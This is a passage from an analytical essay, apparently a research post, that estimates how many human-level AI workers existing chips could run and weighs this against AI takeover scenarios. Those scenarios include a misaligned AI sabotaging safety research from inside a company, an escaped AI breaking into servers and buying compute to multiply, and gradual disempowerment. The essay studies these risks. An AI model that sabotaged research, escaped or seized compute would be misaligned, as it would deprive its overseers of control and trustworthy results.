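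Kidd's factor reduces Karnofsky's 300 million copies to 300,000, roughly the workforce of one very large company. Under the more demanding definitions of a workday, 1 million or 10 million tokens, the worker-years fall from 22 million to 22,000 or from 2.2 million to 2,200. Each of Karnofsky's copies would need between 300 and 2,000 H100s, instead of between a third of one and two. Karnofsky had checked that his argument survived a hundredfold increase in running costs, but another factor of ten removes most of the remaining copies. Kidd concluded that he should worry less about AIs that overpower people through numbers or speed, and slightly more about AIs that are individually much more intelligent than people.

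The factor of 1,000 is probably too high as a general estimate, because it comes from o3's most expensive setting. At the cheaper setting, o3 solved three quarters of the puzzles at $26 each, about five times what a person charged. Models also reason at length when they do not need to. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on it.

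Kidd's argument is also open to the conceptual objection that running many copies in parallel is itself a form of inference scaling. On this view, a developer that can run o3 1,024 times on one puzzle already has 1,024 copies, so Karnofsky's population of AI copies is no smaller.

This is true of the computation used but not of the work done. In Karnofsky's scenario, each copy does a separate job. If each job takes 1,000 copies, 300 million copies can do only 300,000 jobs at a time, so counting them as 300 million workers double-counts the chips.

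Running many copies of a weak model also does not reliably match an expert. Ord discusses *Large Language Monkeys*, an experiment in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and took the best answer. Over most of the range, each additional percentage point of success required multiplying the number of attempts by a roughly constant factor. The method is practical only where answers are easy to check. Hacking often meets that condition, since an attack either gets into the system or fails, so a large number of mediocre copies could be dangerous there. The method is impractical for choosing a plan to hold on to power over many years, because nobody can easily test 1,000 such plans.

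The objection does highlight an advantage of inference scaling, that the operator can choose where to use it. Ord points out that using 100,000 times the usual inference on a handful of important tasks could give the performance of a later generation of models, as long as the technique did not plateau first. A developer, or an AI controlling the same chips, could run copies with little reasoning for routine work and save long reasoning for the most important steps.

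### How long expert-level copies would stay scarce

Greenblatt's estimate, from around the same time as Kidd's, begins with a company's budget. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years. Greenblatt supposed that the first AI to match top experts would cost ten times as much as they do, that an expert costs $300 an hour, and that an AI can work about four times as many hours as a person because it never stops. The calculation is then

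$15 million ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human-equivalents

where older estimates had given tens or hundreds of millions.

Greenblatt did not expect the shortage to last. GPT-4o mini, which he judged roughly as capable as GPT-4, came out about a year and a half later and was about 100 times cheaper, which is around a 20-fold improvement per year. With AI speeding up the research, efficiency might improve 50-fold or more per year, which would turn 20,000 human-equivalents into a million within a year. When another commenter asked how long the shortage would last, he replied that three months or less seemed plausible.

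The commenter suggested that such a short delay would make little difference to the outcome. Greenblatt disagreed because, once costs have fallen, the money that used to pay for one expert-level AI worker can pay for one that reasons for much longer and is substantially better than any human. So when expert-level AI labour becomes plentiful, there may already be a small amount of superhuman labour too. People who had prepared for a huge population of human-level copies could face a much smaller but more capable group.

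The cost of matching o3's performance has since fallen much faster than Ord expected. In January 2025 he assumed that costs would fall about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take five years. According to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a Chinese model dated July 2026 scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at two cents per puzzle. That is less than 1% of what a person charges and, after 19 months, about 1/230,000 of ARC Prize's latest figure for o3. Some of the fall may be specific to these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues warn that models now have enough knowledge of the domain to contaminate the results, even when the puzzles are secret.

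The harder ARC-AGI-2 has followed a similar course. In late 2025 a program that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers raised its score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The DeepSeek model scored 61.4% at four cents per puzzle. New abilities can still be expensive when they first appear. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the test at $26,000. The o3 episode therefore supports the claim that a new ability can be too expensive to use widely at first, but gives little reason to expect this to last for years.

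### When inference becomes training

Ord's reassuring conclusions all concern inference at deployment, meaning computation used for users' tasks. Developers can also use inference during training, by letting a model reason at length, keeping its best answers, and training the next model to produce answers of that quality directly. The long reasoning then happens once, and every copy of the new model benefits from it. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on the output of o1.

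His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It began with a network that looked at a position and guessed, at first randomly, which moves were good and who would win. DeepMind then repeated two steps:

- Amplification: the program played 25,000 games against itself, consulting the network thousands of times to search ahead before each move. This made it much stronger than the network alone.
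- Distillation: DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the winner of each game, so that its first guess improved.

The better network then guided a better search, and so on. Within 36 hours the program had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for that version and a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, the final network was still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

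If the same process worked for language models, an ability that first needed 1,000 times the usual inference could end up in a model that ran at the ordinary price. The older arithmetic would then apply again, and the developer could also run copies on the many chips left over from producing the training data. Ord warns that this route could also shorten the time to human-level AI.

AlphaGo Zero also gives reason to doubt that distillation would recover everything. Its final network was more than 2,000 rating points weaker without search than with it. A game of Go has a definite winner, which gives training a reliable signal that most kinds of work lack. In the October version, Ord noted that nobody had yet seen an AI company make the full loop work for language models.

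The evidence since then is indirect. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes them cheaper to run, and that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year. Both trends make it cheaper to generate long chains of reasoning as training data. Outsiders cannot tell from published results whether any company is repeating the two steps as DeepMind did. A company could repeat them many times before releasing anything, and by then the model might be cheap enough to run in large numbers.

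## The view that a takeover does not need many copies

Kidd's estimate left him slightly more worried about AIs that are individually much more intelligent than people, which others had worried about all along. If one such system, or a few ordinary ones in the right jobs, could take over, the number of AI workers the chips can run matters less. But even a single system needs some computing power, and most people who make these arguments do not say how much.

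### One very capable system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this view in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an AI with "cognitive superpowers". As Karnofsky summarises them on Cold Takes, such an AI could improve its own design, break into software worldwide, manipulate people, and develop weapons that are cheap and quick to build. It would also plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop. Outnumbering the AI might not help humans, just as a thousand amateurs voting on each move would still lose to a modern chess program.

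Early versions of the argument assumed that this AI would need very little compute to run. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, recalls the scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky promoted a decade or two ago, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little compute. Byrnes still takes this scenario seriously, and he defended the low compute requirement in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He estimates that the brain's synapses pass on at most about 10^14 signals per second, and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a generous upper limit for human-level AI. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He also estimates that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's memory.

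Byrnes's estimate is for a human-level mind at human speed, and it depends on someone finding an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. Today's models are far less efficient, mostly because they need so much memory. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 60 of these cards. One commenter on the hardware post accepted the figure of 10^14 but objected that graphics chips run neural circuits very differently from brains. A synapse computes in the same place it stores its strength, whereas a chip has to fetch each parameter from memory.

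*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that the brain is already so efficient that an AI would have little room to make itself vastly cheaper to run. One calculation from the surrounding debate assumes that matching one brain takes ten chips and 10 kilowatts, and that overpowering humanity takes the thinking of 10 billion brains. The AI would then need 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts, about five times all the energy the world uses. If better technology made computing a million times more efficient, the same AI would need the equivalent of 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts, which is one large data centre. But the figure of 10 billion brains is a guess, and the calculation treats a much better mind as equal to some number of ordinary minds. Nobody knows what that number is, or whether any number would be enough.

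Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a compute budget in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the video channel AI in Context, collects the details because the channel changed several of them when it retold the story. The book's fictional AI, Sable, thinks in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. It produces 100 vectors per second on each of 200,000 GPUs (the type of chip that most AI runs on) for 16 hours, or more than a trillion vectors in total. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the session would cost about $6 million.

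A large developer could afford that, but it is no less computing power than the older counts of copies assumed. Sable's 20 million vectors per second are close to the 23 million tokens per second that Finnveden calculated as a rough minimum for a developer's chips. If each vector is worth one token and a person's workday of thinking is worth 1 million tokens, Sable does as much thinking in those 16 hours as 1.2 million people do in a workday. At 10 million tokens per person, the figure is 120,000 people. Sable counts as one system because its parts share memories and whatever they learn. In the story, it becomes more capable the more machines it runs on, so it would lose ability if it had to move to a smaller cluster. On 2,000 GPUs, the same amount of thinking would take more than two months. AI in Context replaced the single mind with many separate copies to bring the story closer to current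 models.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also leave open whether a superintelligence would be one mind or many. By their definition, it must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish about ten times sooner. Such a system might consist of millions of instances, they note. They give no figure for the computing power needed, but their definition allows a rough estimate. Twenty thousand experts would put in 50 million workdays over ten years. Matching that in one year with human-level copies would take about 1.6 million tokens per second if a workday takes 1 million tokens, or 16 million if it takes 10 million. Davidson estimates that the chips that trained GPT-4 could produce 3 million tokens per second, so a superintelligence built this way would need between half as many chips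 and five times as many, or more if each token came from a larger model.

A smarter design might need much less compute, but there is no evidence yet of how much less. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a *fixed* AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They add that more advanced AIs might need much more compute, which could offset some of the savings. Even if the first superintelligence is expensive, it could still be dangerous if its developer is willing to pay.

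### A few copies that think fast

Speed could also make up for small numbers. In AI 2027, copies think roughly 50 times faster than people, so each would get through a year of thought in about a week. This matters most for work that is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before. One mathematician who thought a thousand times faster could finish a proof in a thousandth of the time, which a thousand mathematicians at normal speed could not do. In a conflict, the faster side could also respond to a countermeasure while its opponents were still discussing it.

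By Steinhardt's rule, a copy that runs 25 times faster needs as much hardware as 125 ordinary copies. In Dean's example, the smallest group of chips that reached 1,350 tokens per second had the arithmetic throughput of 1,000 H100s and served ten copies. That is a small amount of computing power for an AI company, but speed also depends on the type of chip. Erdil calculated a much lower speed limit for ordinary H100s, so an AI that had to use whatever chips it could rent would lose much of its speed.

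The physical world imposes a separate limit. Suppose a fraction w of a project's time goes on waiting for things that thinking cannot hurry, and the AI does the rest s times as fast as people. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If 20% of a project's time is spent waiting, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast finishes the project only 4.6 times as fast, and no thinking speed could make it more than five times as fast. If waiting takes up 1% of the time, the AI finishes about 34 times as fast.

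Genewein and colleagues give reasons to expect that even a fast AI would have to wait a lot in some fields. Organisms, economies and societies change in real time, so experiments on them can go faster only if a simulation is accurate enough to replace the real experiment. Building things takes time, energy and materials. Speed would therefore help most with hacking and software, where there is little to wait for. It would help less with persuading people, who take hours to answer a message, and least with building factories or testing weapons. An AI could still get experimental results sooner by running many experiments in parallel, but it would then need more equipment and probably more copies.

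### AIs that already have important jobs

An AI that a company or government already trusts with important work needs no budget of its own, because its operator pays for the computing. In a 2024 personal post, *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the danger from such AIs if they are roughly as capable as people and have goals their developers did not intend. One doing safety research might distort the results so that later models keep those goals, and one working inside a government might act against that government's interests.

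Hubinger expects most of the *direct* risk of takeover to come from more intelligent models. But he thinks the decisive mistake may happen earlier, around when AIs start doing most AI safety research. If human-level systems corrupted that research, a later system could take over without anyone having seen the danger, and the earlier systems would never need to overpower anyone.

Hubinger gives no compute figure, and the extra compute needed could be close to zero. If an agent used 5% more tokens than its job required, the difference would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs that Bai and colleagues measured. High running costs might not keep AI out of sensitive jobs either. If an expert-level AI cost ten times as much as a human expert, its owner would save it for the most valuable work, which is often where sabotage would do the most harm. With fewer copies, however,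 people can check more of what each one does. Hubinger's scenarios also require several copies to follow the same plan in different jobs without arousing suspicion, which takes considerable ability even when the computing is free.

Wider use would give AIs more such positions. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AIs are more likely to gather the resources to disempower people if they already hold crucial roles in the economy. Her range for how many copies of an AI engineer could run at once goes from thousands to hundreds of millions, but this argument could hold even near the bottom of that range.

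One reader who worked through Karnofsky's scenario in 2022 similarly doubted that hundreds of millions of AI workers would be useful so soon after the first one appeared in 2036. A manager who suddenly receives a million new employees has to create jobs and a chain of command for them. The AI workers' inventions would still have to go through prototypes, trials and regulators, and the first developer might keep its lead for only six months to two years.

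The reader also expected heavy government involvement. At 2021 prices, Karnofsky's training run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. Falling prices would reduce that, but the United States and China would still want the technology for its strategic value. Each might use its AIs for weapons, surveillance and mining before ordinary science. They might also build research sites with their own power supplies, fortified against spies and missiles. Such a site could serve as the AI "headquarters" in Karnofsky's scenario, and humans would have built and defended it. The reader therefore found a takeover plausible without huge numbers of copies. This version also has no minimum compute budget, but it depends on a state willing to pay for the chips and guard them.

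### Growing from a single copy

Karnofsky also considered a world in which people are cautious and run human-level AI on only a tiny share of their computers. He thought this might be more dangerous in some ways, because an escaped AI would face little competition for server space. He described this world with the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In his scenario, a single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, finds some human allies, and earns money to pay for more. From outside, the operation might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business.

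Karnofsky does not give a minimum budget for this route. At the running cost he assumes elsewhere, ten copies would need somewhere between three and twenty H100s. With Kidd's thousandfold increase, they would need 3,000 to 20,000, which is much harder to hide or steal. (Whether an unauthorised AI could get hold of such hardware is a separate question.)

This route costs more than its starting budget because it still needs a large population in the end. How quickly the population could grow depends on the cost ratio. Suppose ten copies sell all their work and spend everything they earn on computing for the following month. If the ratio is 0.1, the population grows tenfold each month and reaches a million in five months. At 0.5, it doubles each month and reaches a million in about 17 months. At 0.9, it takes nine years. These times are optimistic because they assume that buyers and spare chips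 never run out and that nobody notices. An AI that stole its computing could grow without making a profit, but only until it ran out of machines to steal or was caught. The number of copies and their running costs therefore matter almost as much in this scenario as in Karnofsky's main one, although they matter later.

### Whether the first dangerous agents could plan well

Some people expect even fairly weak AIs to be good at planning a takeover, because they have more working memory than people. Human armies need a simple strategy that everyone can remember, whereas an AI might follow a thousand plans in parallel and switch between them constantly, as chess programs seem to do.

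The counterargument is that agents built on language models are particularly weak at long-term planning and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first agents capable of serious harm might therefore plan badly, need unusually large amounts of compute to produce good plans, and plan less as a result. A chess program can evaluate millions of positions with little compute because the rules specify exactly what each move does. An agent planning a takeover has no such rules and can test most of its ideas only by trying them, which risks discovery.

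This has some support, since Bai and colleagues found that agents tend to spend heavily on problems they cannot solve. If that weakness persists, an AI with a small budget could waste most of it on plans that cannot work. This would make the small-start route less likely and would also weaken Hubinger's scenarios, since he lists planning among the abilities they require. Failed attempts might also alert people to the danger.

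The objection applies only to the first dangerous agents. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make agents better at long projects, and those improvements would also make agents better at carrying out harmful plans. The objection is also weak when applied to a superintelligence, which is a good planner by definition.

### Losing control without a plot

Humans might also lose control without any AI planning a takeover. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described two ways this could happen in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In the first, AI becomes very good at pursuing what people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, while people become less able to get what they actually care about. In the second, influence-seeking AIs become widespread because they behave well, which is the best way to gain influence. Eventually a crisis makes many automated systems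 fail together, and people can no longer manage without them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the idea without assuming a coordinated grab for power. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Companies and states have a reason to care what people want because people work, spend their wages and pay taxes. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens. A company that keeps humans making its decisions loses business to one that does not, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as the combined effect of many AIs, not the result of a single agent or event.

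Neither Christiano nor Kulveit and colleagues give a compute budget, though Kulveit and colleagues note that companies can copy AI workers "at the cost of computing resources". In its full form, this scenario could need more copies than any other. Replacing a billion office workers at 1 million tokens each per workday would take about 12 billion tokens per second, around 500 times Finnveden's minimum. At 10 million tokens each, it would take ten times as much. But people could lose influence well before they lost their jobs. Replacing a million senior managers and officials at 1 million tokens each per workday would take about half of Finnveden's minimum.

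In this scenario, companies and governments pay for AI as long as it is worth its price, so no AI has to steal or earn the money. The scenario therefore depends especially heavily on the cost ratio, which displaced workers can push back up by accepting lower pay. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that human workers come with payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that mostly do not apply to AI. Competition might also lead some organisations to adopt AI before it saves money, if AI makes better or faster decisions.

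Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would resist this. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the trend but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and open conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence the law and public opinion. Jedlička's objection is more convincing if AI stays expensive. Companies would then replace people one occupation at a time, and those who lost their jobs first could organise while most voters were still earning wages.

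## How many AI workers existing computers could run

Replacing most office workers would take hundreds of millions of AI workers, while sabotage from inside one company might take a handful. Most takeover scenarios fall in between, so it matters how many AI workers today's chips could run. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated this number for OpenAI running GPT-5. Its median was 7 million human-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

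### From OpenAI's chips to seven million workers

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models for customers. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, those chips could do 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a day. Epoch AI then assumed that OpenAI stores each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the chips at least twice as fast, but that they reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed. That leaves about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce between 17 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

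Epoch AI checked this against usage figures. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier, which suggests around 4 billion by September. If each message used 4,000 tokens, and companies that build OpenAI's models into their own software added another 25%, GPT-5 would have been generating 20 trillion tokens a day. The number of messages is fairly reliable, but their average length is a guess, and the total is proportional to it. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, more than 30 trillion a day, so the size of the estimate is at least plausible.

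The estimate loses most of its precision in the last step, which divides these tokens by the number equivalent to a person's workday. A workday of 240,000 tokens, based on human thinking speed, gives 80 million workers. A range of 800,000 to 8 million tokens, based on tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods because neither suits every job. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a human translator would think, but it uses many more than a person would to debug a program.

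The median of 7 million AI workers corresponds to 2.7 million tokens per worker per day and about 15 workers per chip. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and 700 times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies, but about a hundredth of the number of human workers in the world.

### Dividing by the brain

An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's, rather than counting tokens. The usual estimate, 10^15 FLOP/s, comes from a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy by Joe Carlsmith, who thought it more likely than not that this would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. At 10^15 FLOP/s per worker, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day could run only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only about 70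 times as large.

Much of the gap comes from working hours. The brain method counts minds that run day and night, whereas Epoch AI's workers work eight hours a day, so each mind does the work of three workers. Measured in eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, which shrinks the gap from 70-fold to 20-fold. The choice of brain estimate could account for most of the rest. With Byrnes's preferred figure of 10^14 FLOP/s, the same chips could run 3.5 million workers, which is half of Epoch AI's median and well within its interval.

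For current models, the token method is better supported because it starts from work that a real model has done. It implies that each of the 7 million workers uses about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s during working hours, which is less than either brain estimate. But this figure covers only tasks GPT-5 can already do. The brain estimates are meant for a system that can do everything a person can, and GPT-5's token counts don't measure the compute needed for the tasks it fails.

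### Which assumption matters most for a future model

The compute needed per token is also a guess for a future model. Suppose that a developer in 2030 trains a model for 100 days with 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about the size of the largest run that Epoch AI's 2024 projection allowed for that year. Its chips must then deliver an average of 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Suppose also that one AI worker processes text nonstop at human reading speed, about 5.3 tokens per second.

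The lowest count, 20,000 workers, assumes that the compute needed to generate a token grows in proportion to training compute. Training GPT-3 took about 900 billion times as much compute as generating one token with it, and the count applies the same ratio to the 2030 model. A training run's compute is enough to run the model on three times as many tokens as it trained on, so this ratio implies that the 2030 model would train on only 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did. Developers passed that figure years ago. If the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, its developer could run 660,000 workers on the same chips.

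The highest count assumes, as Aschenbrenner did, that a token costs no more than it did with GPT-4. Estimates of ChatGPT's traffic in 2024 suggest that OpenAI was generating about 9 million tokens per second. The 2030 training run is almost 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, and if computing for users grew as much, it could support 16 billion workers. (Epoch AI's lower figure for OpenAI's output, 100 billion tokens a day, would make it 2 billion.)

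Counting chips gives an estimate in between. If an H100 generates 256 tokens per second with GPT-4, and the 2030 model has 100 times as many parameters, the same chip would generate only 2.56 tokens per second with the 2030 model. A company with 102 million H100-equivalents could then run 50 million workers. The brain method, at 10^15 FLOP/s per worker, gives 23 million workers for the training chips.

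All the counts based on tokens treat a token from the AI as equal to a token of human thought. To correct for this, let v be the amount of work in one AI token, relative to one human token. Then

**number of AI workers = available computing power × v ÷ (compute per token × tokens a person uses per second)**

If v is 0.1, the AI needs ten tokens where a person needs one, so the chips can run a tenth as many workers as they could if v were 1. The table shows how much each assumption changes the result.

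| Assumption | Low count | High count | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per token in 2030 | 20,000 (grows with training compute) | 16 billion (same as GPT-4) | 800,000 |
| Work per token, v, in the chip count | 5,000 (v = 0.0001) | 50 million (v = 1) | 10,000 |
| Human tokens per second, in the chip count | 20 million (13.3, all speech, writing and thought) | 225 million (1.2, typing speed) | 11 |
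| Computing power of a brain | 23 million (10^15 FLOP/s) | 230 million (10^14 FLOP/s) | 10 |
| Share of rated speed that memory allows, in the chip count | 50 million (15%) | 165 million (50%) | 3 |

The compute needed per token affects the number of AI workers far more than any other factor, and the record so far favours the higher counts. In the chip count, 102 million H100-equivalents produce about 23 trillion tokens a day in 2030. OpenAI was already producing about 19 trillion a day in 2025, with 480,000 chips. The gap arises because the chip count is based on much larger models, and models have not grown that way. GPT-5 seems to use fewer parameters per token than GPT-4 did, so a 2030 model with 100 times as many would be a sharp break with the trend.

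The range for v can also be narrowed. If a day of human thought is 240,000 tokens and GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's work on METR's tasks, then v is between 0.03 and 0.3 on those tasks. It could be much lower for work near the limit of a model's ability.

### Whose chips to count

The number of workers also depends on the supply of computing power, which is disputed too. Many estimates count only the chips that trained the model. One argument for this is that the first company to build human-level AI would struggle to get more chips because its rivals would be competing for them. A government that built the AI might refuse to run it on anyone else's machines for fear of theft. Epoch AI also found that splitting computing evenly between training and inference is close to the best division. A developer that did this would have about as many chips running models as training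 them, and could run twice as many workers if it stopped training.

Byrnes thinks this numerator is far too small for most purposes. If only one company had AI that could do any remote job, it could earn money by running it on rented chips, so it could outbid cloud providers' other customers and keep expanding until it had most of the world's computing power. If two companies had such AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run human-level AI whoever won. The same would happen if the model leaked onto the internet, or if an AI escaped and spread copies of itself. Byrnes accepts that a cautious government might keep its AI on its own servers, but he expects this to last only a few months, which would matter only if the government used the time for something decisive. For nearly all planning, he would divide the world's total computing power, including home computers, by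 10^14 FLOP/s.

He assumes a future kind of AI that is not a language model, so his divisor does not apply to GPT-5 and its successors. His argument about the numerator does apply, but it depends on the cost ratio, because a company can outbid everyone for chips only if its AI workers earn more than the chips cost. The company would also have to wait for existing contracts to end. For an AI that tries to seize power within days of being trained, the right numerator is the number of chips its developer has. The worldwide total is a better guide to Karnofsky's main scenario, in which humans spend years putting AI to work throughout the economy.

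### From one company to the world

The choice changes the answer by a factor of about 40. *Compute as People*, a blog post that converts chips into human labour, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's chips came to about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that the total has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Together these figures suggest a total of around 20 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, which could run nearly 300 million workers at 15 workers per chip.

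That is an upper bound for the hardware and software of the time, and it covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do. It assumes that every AI chip in the world runs models, with none left for training. If only 44% of the chips ran models, as at OpenAI, the total would fall to about 130 million. The upper bound also assumes that all the chips run models as well as OpenAI's do, but H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, and many chips are short of memory. The figure of 15 workers per chip is based mostly on chat traffic, which uses less memory than agents' long conversations. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for OpenAI becomes 17 million to 12 billion workers when scaled up to the world.

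Two blog posts that tried to count AI workers for the whole world got far lower numbers. *Compute as People* estimated 8 million for the end of 2024. It used METR's work to estimate that about $80 of model use could replace 13 hours of human labour, or $6 per hour. Renting an H100 on Amazon's cloud cost twice that per hour, so one H100 could do the work of two people at once. The $6 includes the AI company's profit margin, so the chips could probably do more. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimated 6.8 million in early 2026. As checks, it also made estimates from the industry's revenue, which gave about 8 million, and from its electricity supply, which gave 15 million.

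The estimates of 6.8 million and 300 million AI workers differ mostly in which chips they include and how many hours those chips work. The lower estimate assumes that 3.6 million chips are running models rather than 20 million, a factor of 5.6. It also counts only the workers that can run at the same moment, although chips that serve eight-hour workers could serve three shifts a day, which adds a factor of 3. A further factor of 2.4 comes from assuming that each chip generates about 190 tokens per second, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply 460. The two estimates nearly agree on how much an AI worker needs for a workday, at 2.9 million and 2.7 million tokens.

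### Hundreds of millions by the end of 2027

Newer data give higher estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it split its computing about evenly between inference and research that year. If half of those chips were used for inference, they could run 13 million AI workers at the 2025 rate.

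That rate has probably improved since. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while its computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The same raw computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that newer chips can improve at running models by much more than their arithmetic speed suggests.

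The most recent worldwide estimate, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), starts from high-bandwidth memory rather than FLOP. This is the fast memory next to the processor in AI chips, and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye took projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips it could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the result is 33 to 171 million agents using the best models of 2026. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times a full-time employee's hours, so these agents would supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million people. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents, supplying the working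 hours of 8 billion people.

Li and Bye count the hours that agents run, whereas Epoch AI's 2025 estimate counts the work they do. An agent that generated 50 tokens per second without a break would produce 4.3 million tokens a day. At 2.7 million tokens per workday, that is the work of 1.6 people rather than four. If all the agents ran at that speed, 33 to 171 million of them would do the work of about 50 to 270 million people. They might do less, since agents also wait for software tools to respond, or more, if newer models need fewer tokens per job.

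Even the low end is far more than the 1 to 22 million workers that Karnofsky's, Aschenbrenner's and Dean's estimates imply when measured the same way. However, their estimates are for one developer, while Li and Bye's covers all the chips that manufacturers could build in three years. The hardware for a very large AI workforce is therefore no longer far off, but it is less certain that anyone will use it for that. Construction delays could keep some chips out of service past 2027. And if only 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would need to earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year from it, while Li and Bye expect about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if revenue keeps growing fivefold a year.

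### What the word "worker" leaves out

In all these estimates, an AI worker is an amount of output on tasks that the AI already does successfully, whereas a human employee can usually learn whatever else the job requires. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, separates the number of digital workers available for tasks that AI can do from the share of all tasks that AI can do. More chips directly increase the number of workers, but they increase the share of tasks only if developers use them to train better models or if longer reasoning lets the AI do harder tasks.

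The share of work that AI is able to do can change quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score therefore rose about 16-fold in 13 months, several times faster than the supply of computing power. An estimate that was right about the number of AI workers in 2025 could be badly out of date about what they can do.

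On the other 59% of projects, Fable 5.2's work was not as good as a professional's. Running more copies would not necessarily help, because none of the designs will be suitable if every copy gets the client's requirements wrong.

Reliability matters more when jobs depend on one another. A plan with five stages, each as long as the agent's time horizon, has about a 3% chance of success if every stage must work the first time. An agent that notices its failures and can try again needs only about twice the computing power, but no amount of computing power makes up for failures it doesn't notice. Agents also take longer than people on some kinds of work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* cites research in which agents using ordinary desktop software needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people.

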